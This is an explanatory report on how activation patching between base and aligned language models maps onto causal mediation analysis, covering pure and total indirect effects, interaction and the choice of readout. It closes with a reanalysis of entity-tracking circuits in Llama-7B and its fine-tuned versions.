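# What activation patching between base and aligned models measures, in terms of causal mediation analysis

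## Background: checkpoints, patched runs and mediation effects

Cross-model activation patching is a method for comparing the internals of two versions of a neural network. A researcher runs both versions on the same input, copies some internal values from one into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that aims to explain a network's behavior by its internal parts. In work on large language models, researchers usually use it to find where further training changed a model. They often report the percentage of the behavioral difference that a set of components "recovers". Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics with roots in epidemiology, provides exact definitions for such percentages.

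### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At every token position the model keeps one running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds to it twice. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the two steps of a layer in this form:

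Z′ = Z + Attn(Norm(Z))

Z″ = Z′ + MLP(Norm(Z′))

Z is the residual stream as it enters the layer, Z″ is the stream as it leaves, and Norm is a rescaling. The attention step, Attn, has several parallel attention heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and each earlier one, combines information from them using these weights, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the product back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities for the next token.

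The plus signs mean that a head adds its output to the stream and leaves the earlier contents in place, so whatever the earlier layers wrote also bypasses the head and reaches the later layers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that the architecture guarantees such a bypass for every component, and that the bypass of an attention head also includes the other heads in its layer. If a researcher overwrites the output of one head, the later layers receive a new value from that head and the old values from everything else. Those layers are nonlinear, so the effect of the new value can depend on the old ones.

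### From base model to aligned model

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on example prompts paired with the responses they want. In preference optimization, people or another model compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred response more probable. Some methods do this through a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, and others train on the comparisons directly. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights from any stage of training. An aligned model is a checkpoint that developers have trained from the base model to follow instructions or human preferences.

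Training does not change the architecture, so both checkpoints have the same layers, heads and neurons. A vector from layer 12 of one checkpoint can therefore be inserted at layer 12 of the other. The shared architecture also lets Sun and colleagues describe everything that training did as a difference between two sets of weights.

Matching size would be of little use if the numbers meant different things. Two networks that start from different random weights can use quite different directions in the residual stream for the same information. An aligned model, however, starts as an exact copy of its base model, and this is the reason to expect that a direction keeps roughly its old meaning. How far the expectation holds is a matter for experiment. *Representational Inertia* (2026) tests it by asking whether a fine-tuned model can process its base model's activations at a given layer and start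 acting like the base model. (There is also the stricter question of whether an imported state acts on the recipient as a state of its own would, which statisticians treat under the name of consistency.)

### Patching with two prompts and with two models

An activation is any internal value that a model computes during a run. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

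1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest and plots the effects. Copying clean values into a corrupted run is called denoising, and copying corrupted values into a clean run is called noising.

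In cross-model patching, the researcher runs two checkpoints on the same prompt, saving activations from one (the donor) and recording the score of the other (the recipient). The researcher then runs the recipient again, overwriting the chosen activations with the donor's. An aligned-to-base patch tests whether the aligned model's activations introduce the new behavior into the base model, and a base-to-aligned patch tests whether the base model's activations remove it from the aligned model. The donor and recipient runs differ in their weights, rather than in their prompts as in ordinary patching. The recipient keeps its own weights in every layer, including those that process the imported values.

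*Represented but misread* (2026) patched in both directions between base and SFT checkpoints. On textbook summaries, the base version of OLMo 2, an open model, scored -0.12 on the study's measure, and the SFT version scored -0.50. When the base model received the SFT model's states at the positions of the text, its score stayed close to its unpatched score, between -0.17 and -0.05 at all the layers tested. When it received the SFT states at the positions after the text, its score reached -0.50 at layer 12, matching the SFT model's score.

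Patching across checkpoints can also disturb the recipient in ways unrelated to the behavior under study. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this in an experiment on arithmetic. The experimenters took residual-stream states from one post-training checkpoint, run on a problem with the opposite carry, and put them into another checkpoint. They then subtracted the effect of a transfer between the same two checkpoints when both were run on the same problem. The difference is the effect of the carry, without the disruption caused by changing models. The test was exploratory, with 15 eligible problem pairs.

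### Readouts

Researchers need a score to turn the model's outputs into a number. The most common score for short answers is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another ("Paris" minus "Rome"). Another is accuracy, the fraction of answers that are right. For behaviors that show only in longer text, such as refusing a request or giving harmful advice, researchers have the model write many responses, ask a human or a second model to judge each one, and use the rate at which the behavior occurs as the score.

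A common normalization puts the patched score on a scale between the two unpatched ones. *Test, then Route* (2026) applies it to logit differences within a single model, and the same formula serves for two checkpoints:

R = (patched score - recipient score) / (donor score - recipient score)

R is the recovered fraction. It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the recipient reaches the donor's score.

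The value of R depends on the readout even when the runs are the same. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and on every prompt the logit difference is -1 in the base model, 3 in the aligned model and 1 in the patched base model. The patch recovers 50% by logit difference. It recovers 68% by the probability of the right answer, which rises from 0.27 to 0.73 against an aligned value of 0.95. It recovers 100% by accuracy, since every answer changes from wrong to right.

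Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. *Test, then Route* counts a changed answer only if the two candidate answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30, so that a patch that wrecks the output isn't counted as a success. Sun and colleagues found scores on single tokens too narrow for instruction following, so they measured how closely an internal state of the patched model pointed along a direction associated with the instruction, and divided the gain by the gap between the two checkpoints. An R computed this way is a fraction of an internal change, which may differ from the fraction of visible behavior.

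### Mediation analysis: a drug, a headache and aspirin

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The drug is the treatment, aspirin intake is the mediator, and recovery is the outcome. The drug can affect recovery both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin.

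Statisticians describe such cases with potential outcomes. Let t be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 if not. M(t) is the amount of aspirin the patient would take under t, and Y(t, m) is the outcome under treatment t with aspirin intake m. Combining the two gives expressions such as Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a patient who gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as without it. With one treatment and one mediator there are four combinations. Here are invented values for them, in recoveries per 100 patients:

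| | Aspirin as without the drug, M(0) | Aspirin as with the drug, M(1) |
|---|---|---|
| No drug (t = 0) | 20 | 30 |
| Drug (t = 1) | 40 | 70 |

The total effect (TE) is 70 - 20 = 50 recoveries. The pure direct effect (PDE) is the effect of giving the drug while keeping the aspirin at its untreated level, which is 40 - 20 = 20 recoveries.

The indirect effect can be defined in two ways. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the effect of changing only the aspirin while withholding the drug, which is 30 - 20 = 10. The total indirect effect (TIE) is the effect of the same change while giving the drug, which is 70 - 40 = 30. The difference of 20 is the interaction (INT), the recoveries that occur only when the drug and the extra aspirin are combined. The total effect is therefore TE = PIE + PDE + INT, or 50 = 10 + 20 + 20. The share of the drug's effect that goes through aspirin is 20% by the PIE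 and 60% by the TIE, and both figures are correct.

*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives a simplified medical case in which the PIE and TIE differ as much as possible. Acid reflux damages the esophagus, which can lead to cancer, but the damage heals if the reflux stops. The damage causes cancer only while the reflux is present, so the PIE is zero, the whole effect is interaction, and the TIE equals the total effect. High radiation exposure, by contrast, can damage the gonads irreversibly. Infertility follows whether or not the exposure continues, so the PIE accounts for the whole effect.

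The gap can also be small in practice. Coman, Thoemmes and Fifield (2017), in *Causal Effects in Mediation Modeling*, reanalyzed a weight-loss trial in which better food habits were the mediator. The indirect share was 29% using the PIE and 25% using the TIE. The two were close because the interaction was only about 3% of the total effect, and it was not statistically significant.

### Where the effects come from, and what authors call them

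*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) posed the problem of separating direct from indirect effects in epidemiology. It showed that when the exposure and the intermediate variable interact, even a trial that randomizes both the exposure and an intervention on the intermediate cannot separate them. Pearl then gave general definitions of both effects for nonlinear systems, where he said the indirect effect had previously lacked operational meaning.

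In medicine, the obstacle is the mixed outcome Y(1, M(0)), because to observe it a doctor would have to treat a patient while knowing how much aspirin the patient would have taken untreated. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that a strict follower of Karl Popper would call claims about such outcomes metaphysics, since no physical experiment can refute them.

Neural networks avoid this difficulty. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models and pointed out that one can run a model on the same text under any intervention. Their treatment was an edit to a prompt, for example from "The nurse said that" to "The man said that". Their mediators were neurons and attention heads, and their outcome was the probability of "he" relative to "she". In cross-model patching, the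 treatment is the choice of checkpoint and the mediator is the patched activation. Researchers can compute all four combinations of the two by running the models, so they don't have to estimate the interaction, but they still have to decide whether to credit it to the mediator.

The terminology obscures this decision because "natural indirect effect" can mean either the PIE or the TIE. Pearl uses it for the effect of changing only the mediator while withholding the treatment, which is the PIE. Ding's textbook uses it for the TIE, so that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total. Work on language models has inherited this ambiguity. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use the term for the TIE and explain in a footnote that Pearl used it for what they call the PIE. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also uses it for the TIE. The names PIE and TIE avoid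 the ambiguity.

A recovered fraction depends on the activations and positions patched, the direction of the patch, the readout, and the treatment of the interaction. A claim that a patch recovers 80% of a behavior can therefore be interpreted only if these choices are stated.

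## What a patch between two checkpoints estimates

The notation for Pearl's drug example also applies to cross-model patching, with prompts in place of patients. The treatment t is 0 for the base model and 1 for the aligned model, and the mediator M is the patched activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last token. On a given prompt, M has the value M0 in the base model and M1 in the aligned model. Y(t, m) is the score of checkpoint t on that prompt when the researcher sets the activation to m.

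### Four runs and their arithmetic

Two checkpoints and two mediator values give four runs.

| Run | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Y(0, M0) | Runs the base model without a patch |
| Y(0, M1) | Runs the base model with the aligned model's activation (aligned-to-base patch) |
| Y(1, M0) | Runs the aligned model with the base model's activation (base-to-aligned patch) |
| Y(1, M1) | Runs the aligned model without a patch |

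The mediator M is only the patched activation. The first argument of Y covers everything else that differs between the checkpoints, including the later layers, the other heads in the same layer, and whatever part of the earlier layers' output reaches the score without passing through M.

The effects are differences between these scores:

TE = Y(1, M1) - Y(0, M0)

PIE = Y(0, M1) - Y(0, M0)

TIE = Y(1, M1) - Y(1, M0)

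PDE = Y(1, M0) - Y(0, M0)

INT = Y(1, M1) - Y(0, M1) - Y(1, M0) + Y(0, M0)

The last line is the expression for mediated interaction in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. It is a difference between two differences, and its terms can be grouped in two ways. INT equals TIE - PIE, which is how much larger the effect of the new activation is in the aligned model than in the base model. It is also how much larger the effect of changing the rest of the network is with the new activation than with the old one.

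To derive the decomposition of the total effect, add and subtract Y(1, M0):

TE = [Y(1, M1) - Y(1, M0)] + [Y(1, M0) - Y(0, M0)] = TIE + PDE

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, refer to this step as a telescoping sum. Replacing TIE with PIE + INT gives

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

The identity holds for any four numbers, so the parts adding up is no evidence that the model contains three separate processes. For a set of prompts, the researcher averages each of the four scores and applies the same formulas to the averages.

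### The two directions give different fractions

In an aligned-to-base patch the base model is the recipient, so the recovered fraction is

R = [Y(0, M1) - Y(0, M0)] / [Y(1, M1) - Y(0, M0)] = PIE / TE

In a base-to-aligned patch the aligned model is the recipient. The numerator and the denominator both change sign, and the signs cancel:

R = [Y(1, M0) - Y(1, M1)] / [Y(0, M0) - Y(1, M1)] = TIE / TE

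The base-to-aligned fraction minus the aligned-to-base fraction equals the interaction divided by the total effect (INT / TE), so the two are equal only if there is no interaction. Two invented sets of scores show how much the fractions can differ.

| | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M0), base model | 0 | 0 |
| Y(0, M1), aligned-to-base patch | 2 | 9 |
| Y(1, M0), base-to-aligned patch | 1 | 9 |
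| Y(1, M1), aligned model | 10 | 10 |
| PIE | 2 | 9 |
| PDE | 1 | 9 |
| INT | 7 | -8 |
| R, aligned-to-base | 20% | 90% |
| R, base-to-aligned | 90% | 10% |

In the synergy case, the new activation alone adds 2 points and the rest of the aligned model alone adds 1, but together they add 10. In the redundancy case, either one alone adds 9 points, and together they add 10. A researcher who ran only aligned-to-base patches would rank the redundant component far above the synergistic one. Running only base-to-aligned patches would reverse the ranking.

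Both directions estimate a meaningful quantity. In *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, Pearl (2014) describes TE - PDE, which equals the TIE, as the part of the response "owed to" mediation, meaning the part that would disappear if the mediator did not respond to the treatment. The PIE is the part "explained by" mediation, which the mediator's response would produce by itself. Pearl links the first to necessity and the second to sufficiency. In the synergy case, the new activation is necessary for 90% of the effect and sufficient for 20% of it.

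The same article objects to defining the indirect effect as TE - PDE, partly because the result describes a change in the opposite direction from the total effect. A base-to-aligned patch also runs in that opposite direction, since it starts from the aligned model and removes something that training added. The direction matters because neural networks are nonlinear, so undoing a change need not have exactly the opposite effect of making it, as it would in a linear system.

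One can also compute recovered fractions for the rest of the network. The run Y(1, M0) is an aligned model with one activation from the base model, or equivalently a base model with everything except that activation taken from the aligned model. It is therefore also an aligned-to-base patch of the rest of the network, with a recovered fraction of PDE / TE. In the synergy case this fraction is 10% and the component's is 20%, which leaves 70% of the effect unassigned. In the redundancy case the component and the rest recover 90% each, or 180% in total. With base-to-aligned patches, the two fractions sum to 170% for synergy and 20% for redundancy.

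When the whole effect is interaction, as in Ikram and VanderWeele's acid reflux case, the gap between the recovered fractions in the two patching directions is as wide as it can be without redundancy or opposing effects. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0 and 10 give a recovered fraction of 0% in one direction and 100% in the other.

Averaging over prompts can hide interaction. Suppose half of the prompts have the synergy scores and half have the redundancy scores. The average scores are then 0, 5.5, 5 and 10, which give fractions of 55% and 50%. The two directions nearly agree on average, although they differ by 70 or 80 percentage points on every prompt. A check for interaction should therefore include its spread across prompts as well as its mean.

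### Assumptions that hold by construction

In a study of people, researchers observe at most one of the four outcomes for each patient, so they need assumptions to estimate the rest. *A First Course in Causal Inference* lists the standard ones. Three of them rule out confounding, in which a common cause makes two variables move together. They require that, after adjustment for the patients' measured characteristics, no common cause links the drug to recovery, the drug to aspirin intake, or aspirin intake to recovery. If sicker patients take more aspirin, for example, aspirin will look harmful even if it does nothing.

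The fourth assumption, cross-world independence, is that a patient's recovery under one treatment and a given dose of aspirin is statistically independent of how much aspirin the same patient would have taken under the other treatment. No experiment on people can ensure this, because there is "no way to rerun history" (Pearl, 2014).

A researcher can rerun both checkpoints as often as necessary and give them the same prompts. The researcher also sets the mediator directly, which removes confounding between the mediator and the score. The cross-world independence assumption is needed only to infer outcomes such as Y(1, M0) from groups of different people, so a patching study does not need it. The effects can also be measured for each prompt, whereas a medical trial can at best estimate them for a population.

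Because cross-world outcomes are troublesome in medicine, statisticians have developed alternatives. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) reviews two families of them. Interventional effects compare feasible ways of setting the mediator, such as drawing its value at random from those in a treated group. The counterpart in patching would be to import the activation that the aligned model computed on another, randomly chosen prompt. Separable effects come from splitting the treatment into parts that act along different paths.

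The second idea fits neural networks well. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate it with smoking, which exposes a person to both smoke and nicotine. Someone who wears a nicotine patch instead of smoking gets as much nicotine as a smoker but no more smoke than a non-smoker. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) makes this precise by adding a variable to the causal diagram for each part of the treatment. These variables all equal the original treatment in the observed data, but an investigator could in principle set them separately.

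If M is the whole residual stream after some layer, at every token position, a patch between checkpoints splits the treatment in this way. The layers before the patch come from one checkpoint and the layers after it come from the other. Together they form a complete network, which the researcher could save as a third checkpoint.

The split is less clean for a single head. The earlier layers must run twice, once with base weights to produce M0 and once with aligned weights to produce everything that bypasses the head. These layers influence the score both through M and around it, which statisticians call intermediate confounding. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) finds that separable effects then no longer reflect only mediation through M. A network can still be run this way, but the result is harder to interpret because the difference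 between M1 and M0 includes the effects of changes in all the earlier layers, whether or not training changed the head itself.

### Assumptions that need checking

The textbook also assumes composition: setting the mediator to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, so Y(t, Mt) = Y(t). Researchers can test this in software. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, patched a model's own state back into it and got exactly the original logits. Such a test can reveal programming errors, but it doesn't show how the base model handles an activation from the aligned model, which is a matter of consistency. Nabi and Shpitser define consistency as requiring the mechanism behind the outcome to respond to a value in the same way however that value came about. A base model that has never produced anything like M1 may respond to it in ways that have little to do with the behavior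 under study.

The two checkpoints also need to process the same text. Aligned models usually receive text in a chat template, a fixed format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, whereas base models usually receive plain text. If a researcher gives each model its usual format, the treatment combines checkpoint and format, so the total effect includes the effect of the format.

Once the base and aligned models generate different words, they are no longer processing the same text, so the activation at the fiftieth token of one response has no natural counterpart in the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by patching only at prompt positions, or by scoring a single next token after a text that both models share.

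If the scores are computed from sampled responses, each contains random error. INT combines four scores, while a simple effect such as the PIE combines only two. If the errors are independent and equal in size, the standard error of INT is about 1.4 times that of the PIE. An experiment with enough samples to detect a patching effect may therefore have too few to rule out an interaction of similar size.

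### Two uses of "no interaction"

In medical studies, analysts often assume no interaction so that they can identify an effect, that is, calculate it from the available data. If the drug has the same direct effect at every dose of aspirin, they can measure that effect at any one dose and subtract it from the total effect to get the indirect effect.

*A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* constructs an example with no confounding and no synergy between exposure and mediator in any individual. The total effect is a risk difference of 0.5646 and the direct effect is 0.3793, so the difference between them is 0.1853. Multiplying the exposure's effect on the mediator, 0.6036, by the mediator's effect on the outcome, 0.3070, also gives 0.1853. Without such restrictions, the direct effect need not be part of the total effect. Multiplication was long the standard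 approach to mediation, and *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* lists the inability to handle interaction among the method's main limitations.

A patching study does not need to assume "no interaction" for that purpose, but the assumption is also used to justify calling an effect a share of the total. If INT is not zero, the two patching directions give different percentages, and the data give no reason to prefer either. A patching study can measure whether there is an interaction by adding one patched run per prompt in the direction not yet tried.

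Interpreting R as a share also requires a weaker assumption than identification does. Subtracting a direct effect requires that effect to be constant across all relevant mediator values, but R is the same in both directions if the direct effect is the same at M0 and M1.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the readout. The epidemiologist VanderWeele notes that interaction can be present on one scale and absent on another. Suppose the logit difference between two possible answers is -4 in the base model, -2 after a patch in either direction, and 0 in the aligned model. The interaction is 0 - (-2) - (-2) + (-4) = 0, and the patch recovers 50% in both directions. The corresponding probabilities of the first answer are 0.018 in the base model, 0.119 after either patch, and 0.5 in the aligned model. Measured in probabilities, the aligned-to-base patch recovers 21% and the base-to-aligned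 patch recovers 79%.

Both calculations use the same runs, so whether the model shows an interaction depends on the choice of scale. In the natural effect models that *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes, the analyst makes this choice explicitly by picking a link function. With the identity, logarithm or logit link, the direct and indirect effects are differences, risk ratios or odds ratios, respectively. A paper that reports no interaction should name the scale it used.

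### When the later layers differ too

In ordinary patching, the same later layers process both the old activations and the new ones. If the researcher replaces the whole residual stream after some layer at every position, the later layers receive the same input as in the donor run and produce the same output, so R is 100% by construction. Patching between two checkpoints doesn't guarantee this, because the recipient's later layers may respond differently to the same stream.

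This difference also creates a new source of interaction. For ordinary patching, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that INT is zero whenever the later layers act as an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant), and they bound its size by the function's curvature. Their proof uses the same downstream function for all four runs. The following derivation, which is original to this report, allows each checkpoint to have its own.

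Let z be the residual stream just after the patched component. It is the sum of the component's output m and a bypass B, which contains everything else in the stream. Suppose that the later layers of checkpoint t turn z into the score

k_t + w_t · z

The slope w_t is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of the stream, and each entry is the change in the score per unit of that coordinate. The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. On a given prompt each checkpoint has its own bypass B_t, and the patch does not affect it. So

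Y(t, m) = k_t + w_t · (B_t + m) = c_t + w_t · m

where c_t = k_t + w_t · B_t is a constant for that prompt. Inserting the two checkpoints and the two activations into the definitions gives

PIE = w0 · (M1 - M0)

TIE = w1 · (M1 - M0)

PDE = (c1 - c0) + (w1 - w0) · M0

INT = (w1 - w0) · (M1 - M0)

Neither checkpoint has any curvature, but an interaction still occurs if training changed both the component's signal and how later layers use it. With a single set of later layers, w1 equals w0 and the interaction disappears, which agrees with the published result.

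For example, suppose the signal is a single number, training raises it from 1 to 3 and the slope from 1 to 4, and both constants are zero. The score is 1 in the base model, 3 with only the signal changed, 4 with only the slope changed, and 12 in the aligned model. The total effect of 11 is the sum of the PIE (2), the PDE (3) and the interaction (6). Patching the aligned signal into the base model recovers 18% of the total effect, while patching the base signal into the aligned model recovers 73%.

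*A First Course in Causal Inference* includes an exercise in which the mediator is a single number. The outcome depends on the mediator with coefficient θ2 and on the product of treatment and mediator with coefficient θ3, and the treatment changes the mediator by β1. The textbook's indirect effect, which is the TIE, is (θ2 + θ3)β1. For checkpoints, θ2 is the base model's slope, θ2 + θ3 is the aligned model's slope, and β1 is the change in the signal.

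The exercise also shows that the two directions can give effects of opposite sign. It sets β1 = 1, θ2 = 1 and θ3 = -1.5, so the slope is 1 without the treatment and -0.5 with it. If two checkpoints had these slopes, importing the new signal into the base model would raise its score by 1, and removing the new signal from the aligned model would also raise the score, by 0.5. The textbook calls this a mediator paradox because, when half of the units receive the treatment, the treatment raises the mediator and the mediator raises the outcome on average, yet the indirect effect is negative.

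According to the formula, the interaction is zero in three cases: training left the slope unchanged, training left the signal unchanged (which makes the PIE and the TIE zero as well), or training changed the slope only in directions orthogonal to the change in the signal. None of these cases follows from the architecture.

The size of the interaction also depends on how much training changed the model. INT is a product of two changes, so it shrinks faster than the PIE, which contains only one. If training had made only half of each change in the numerical example, the signal would be 2 and the slope 2.5, and the scores would be 1, 2, 2.5 and 5. The PIE would fall from 2 to 1 and the interaction from 6 to 1.5. Very light fine-tuning should therefore produce little interaction relative to the total effect, other things being equal. Released aligned models have usually had far more training,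 and Zhou measured a positive interaction in all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

The affine formula is exact only for affine models. The four scores do not identify the cause of a large INT, because two affine checkpoints can produce any set of four scores. For instance, a signal that rises from 0 to 1, slopes of 2 and 9, and constants of 0 and 1 produce the synergy scores.

A researcher can look for curvature by patching in values between M0 and M1, such as the midpoint, and plotting the score. If the plot bends for either checkpoint, that checkpoint's later layers respond nonlinearly to the patched value. Straight lines with different slopes are consistent with training having changed how the later layers use the signal, but they do not prove it. If a nonlinear layer multiplies the signal by something in the bypass, the slopes can differ even when the later layers' weights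 are identical.

### When the fraction is a share

R is a share of the total effect under the following conditions:

1. Both checkpoints process the same text, and all four scores use the same readout.
2. The total effect is clearly different from zero. Otherwise small errors in the scores produce large changes in R.
3. The PIE and the PDE have the same sign as the total effect. If the component adds 12 points and the rest of the network removes 2, R is 120%, which is not a share of anything.
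4. The interaction is zero, or small compared with the total effect, on the scale that the paper reports. A claim about individual prompts needs this on individual prompts.
5. The recipient responds to the imported activation as it would to the same value arising in its own computation.

The four scores are enough to check the total effect, the signs and the interaction, but consistency needs separate evidence. Shares for several components also require their effects to sum to the total effect, and in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* separately defined path effects need not do so.

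Even when all these conditions are met, R measures the share of an effect that passes through one activation. It does not measure a share of the mechanism behind the behavior, which includes the parts that compute a signal, the parts that pass it on and the parts that act on it.

Suppose a head in the base model already detects harmful requests, and training only makes the later layers respond to the head's output. The output is 5 in both checkpoints. The later layers multiply it by 0 in the base model and by 2 in the aligned model, so the four scores are 0, 0, 10 and 10. There is no interaction, and the head's recovered fraction is 0% in both directions because the patch replaces a value with an identical one. Yet the new behavior depends entirely on the head, since setting its output to zero in both checkpoints removes the difference between them.

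In mediation analysis, the controlled direct effect is the treatment's effect when the mediator has the same fixed value for everyone. The formulas for this effect and the reference interaction in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* add up to the PDE. The reference interaction is the part of the treatment's effect that depends on the mediator being at its untreated level instead of the fixed value. With the fixed value at zero, the head that detects harmful requests has a controlled direct effect of 0 and a reference interaction of 10. Setting an activation to zero in both checkpoints is therefore a different experiment from patching it between them, and the resulting percentages are not comparable.

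Activations that lie in sequence cause the opposite problem. Suppose training changes only the first layer, a head in layer 10 carries the whole change to a head in layer 20, and the change reaches the score by no other route. Each head then has a recovered fraction of 100% in both directions, with no interaction. The two fractions sum to 200%, although training changed neither head's weights. An activation carries the effects of every layer before it, so a researcher has to compare or exchange weights to find out where training acted.

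## Entity tracking in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning the base model Llama-7B on arithmetic had the odd side effect of making it better at tracking which object is in which box. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, which is where the name "cross-model activation patching" comes from. They identified the attention heads that do this tracking in the base model, looked for the same heads in three fine-tuned versions, and then copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into the base model.

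### The task and the circuit

A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence about one of them: "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ... Box F contains the". The correct next token is "apple", and picking one of the seven objects at random would give an accuracy of 0.14. Researchers call the task entity tracking, although nothing moves between boxes in this version.

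The three fine-tuned models were Vicuna-7B, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations with users, and the other two were trained on the same arithmetic data. Goat-7B's developers used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, while FLoat-7B's training updated all the model's weights.

To find the relevant heads in Llama-7B, the researchers used path patching. It replaces what one component passes to another with values from a run on a scrambled prompt, and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. This gave 90 heads, which the researchers pruned to 72 by dropping those that contributed less than 1%. The heads form four groups, which pass information along in this order:

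1. Five Structure Reader heads work at the place where the queried label first appears ("Box F" in the list) and attend to the words of that clause.
2. Twenty Position Detector heads work at the label in the question. They attend back to the earlier mention and pick up the position of the right object in the list.
3. Seven Position Transmitter heads carry this position to the last token.
4. Forty Value Fetcher heads, mostly in later layers, use the position to attend to the object itself and write its identity into the residual stream.

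The researchers established these roles by ordinary patching between prompts. For example, when they patched in the position heads' output from a prompt whose answer was third in the list, the model tended to name the third object in the list it was given. They could not establish what the Structure Readers do, and named them after their attention pattern.

They then tested whether the circuit alone was enough to perform the task. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output, left all the MLPs in place, and measured accuracy again. They did this in all four models, using both the 72-head circuit from Llama-7B and a 175-head circuit they later found in Goat-7B.

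| Model | Full model | Only the Llama-7B circuit | Only the Goat-7B circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored close to zero.

### The patch and the missing run

The researchers patched only from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into Llama-7B, because Vicuna-7B is hardly better than Llama-7B and so left no gap to explain. They replaced the outputs of one group of heads at a time. From Goat-7B they took 56 Value Fetchers, 15 Position Transmitters, 18 Position Detectors and all 39 Structure Readers.

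Patching the Value Fetchers raised Llama-7B from 0.66 to 0.82, the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching the Position Transmitters gave a smaller but still substantial gain. Prakash and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned Value Fetchers encode the right object better and that the fine-tuned Position Transmitters send better positional information.

These are aligned-to-base patches, so the gain is a pure indirect effect. In the notation for four runs, the study supplies three scores for the Value Fetchers:

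Y(0, M0) = 0.66, Y(0, M1) ≈ 0.82, Y(1, M1) = 0.82

The PIE and the total effect are both about 0.16, so the recovered fraction is about 100%. The study reports no base-to-aligned patch, so Y(1, M0) is unknown, and the TIE, the PDE and the interaction can't be calculated. The three known scores imply only that the PDE and the interaction add up to roughly zero. If Goat-7B's score fell to 0.66 when it received the base model's Value Fetcher outputs, the PDE and the interaction would both be zero, and the heads would account for the whole gap in either patching direction. If the score stayed at 0.82, the PDE would be 0.16, the interaction would be -0.16, and the base-to-aligned fraction would be 0%. The rest of the fine-tuned network could then produce the whole gain even with the base model's Value Fetcher outputs.

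An appendix to the study gives some evidence of such redundancy. Knocking out all the Value Fetchers in a model's own circuit reduced Llama-7B to 0.19, but Goat-7B only to 0.41 and FLoat-7B to 0.51. The researchers suggest that the difference may be due to backup heads, which become active when others fail. A knockout is not a base-to-aligned patch, so these results can't replace the missing run, but they make it risky to infer from the 100% that the fine-tuned models depend fully on their Value Fetchers.

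The gains of the two groups also can't be added. The Position Transmitters feed the Value Fetchers, so the sum would count an improvement in the positional signal twice. The Value Fetchers write the answer, so almost any upstream improvement in finding the right object would show up in their output.

### Did fine-tuning enhance an existing mechanism?

The patch shows that Llama-7B's later layers can use the outputs of fine-tuned heads. But the patch alone does not rule out that training built an entirely new way of finding the object and used the old heads only to deliver the answer.

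The evidence for enhancement therefore comes mainly from the other experiments, and it is fairly strong. The 72 heads found in the base model reach an accuracy of 0.73 in Goat-7B and 0.72 in FLoat-7B, which is 89% and 88% of those models' full accuracy and higher than the full accuracy of Llama-7B. In the fine-tuned models, the position heads still carry positions and the Value Fetchers still carry object identities. Training with and without LoRA led to very similar circuits. These results make it unlikely that the fine-tuned models solve the task by an unrelated method.

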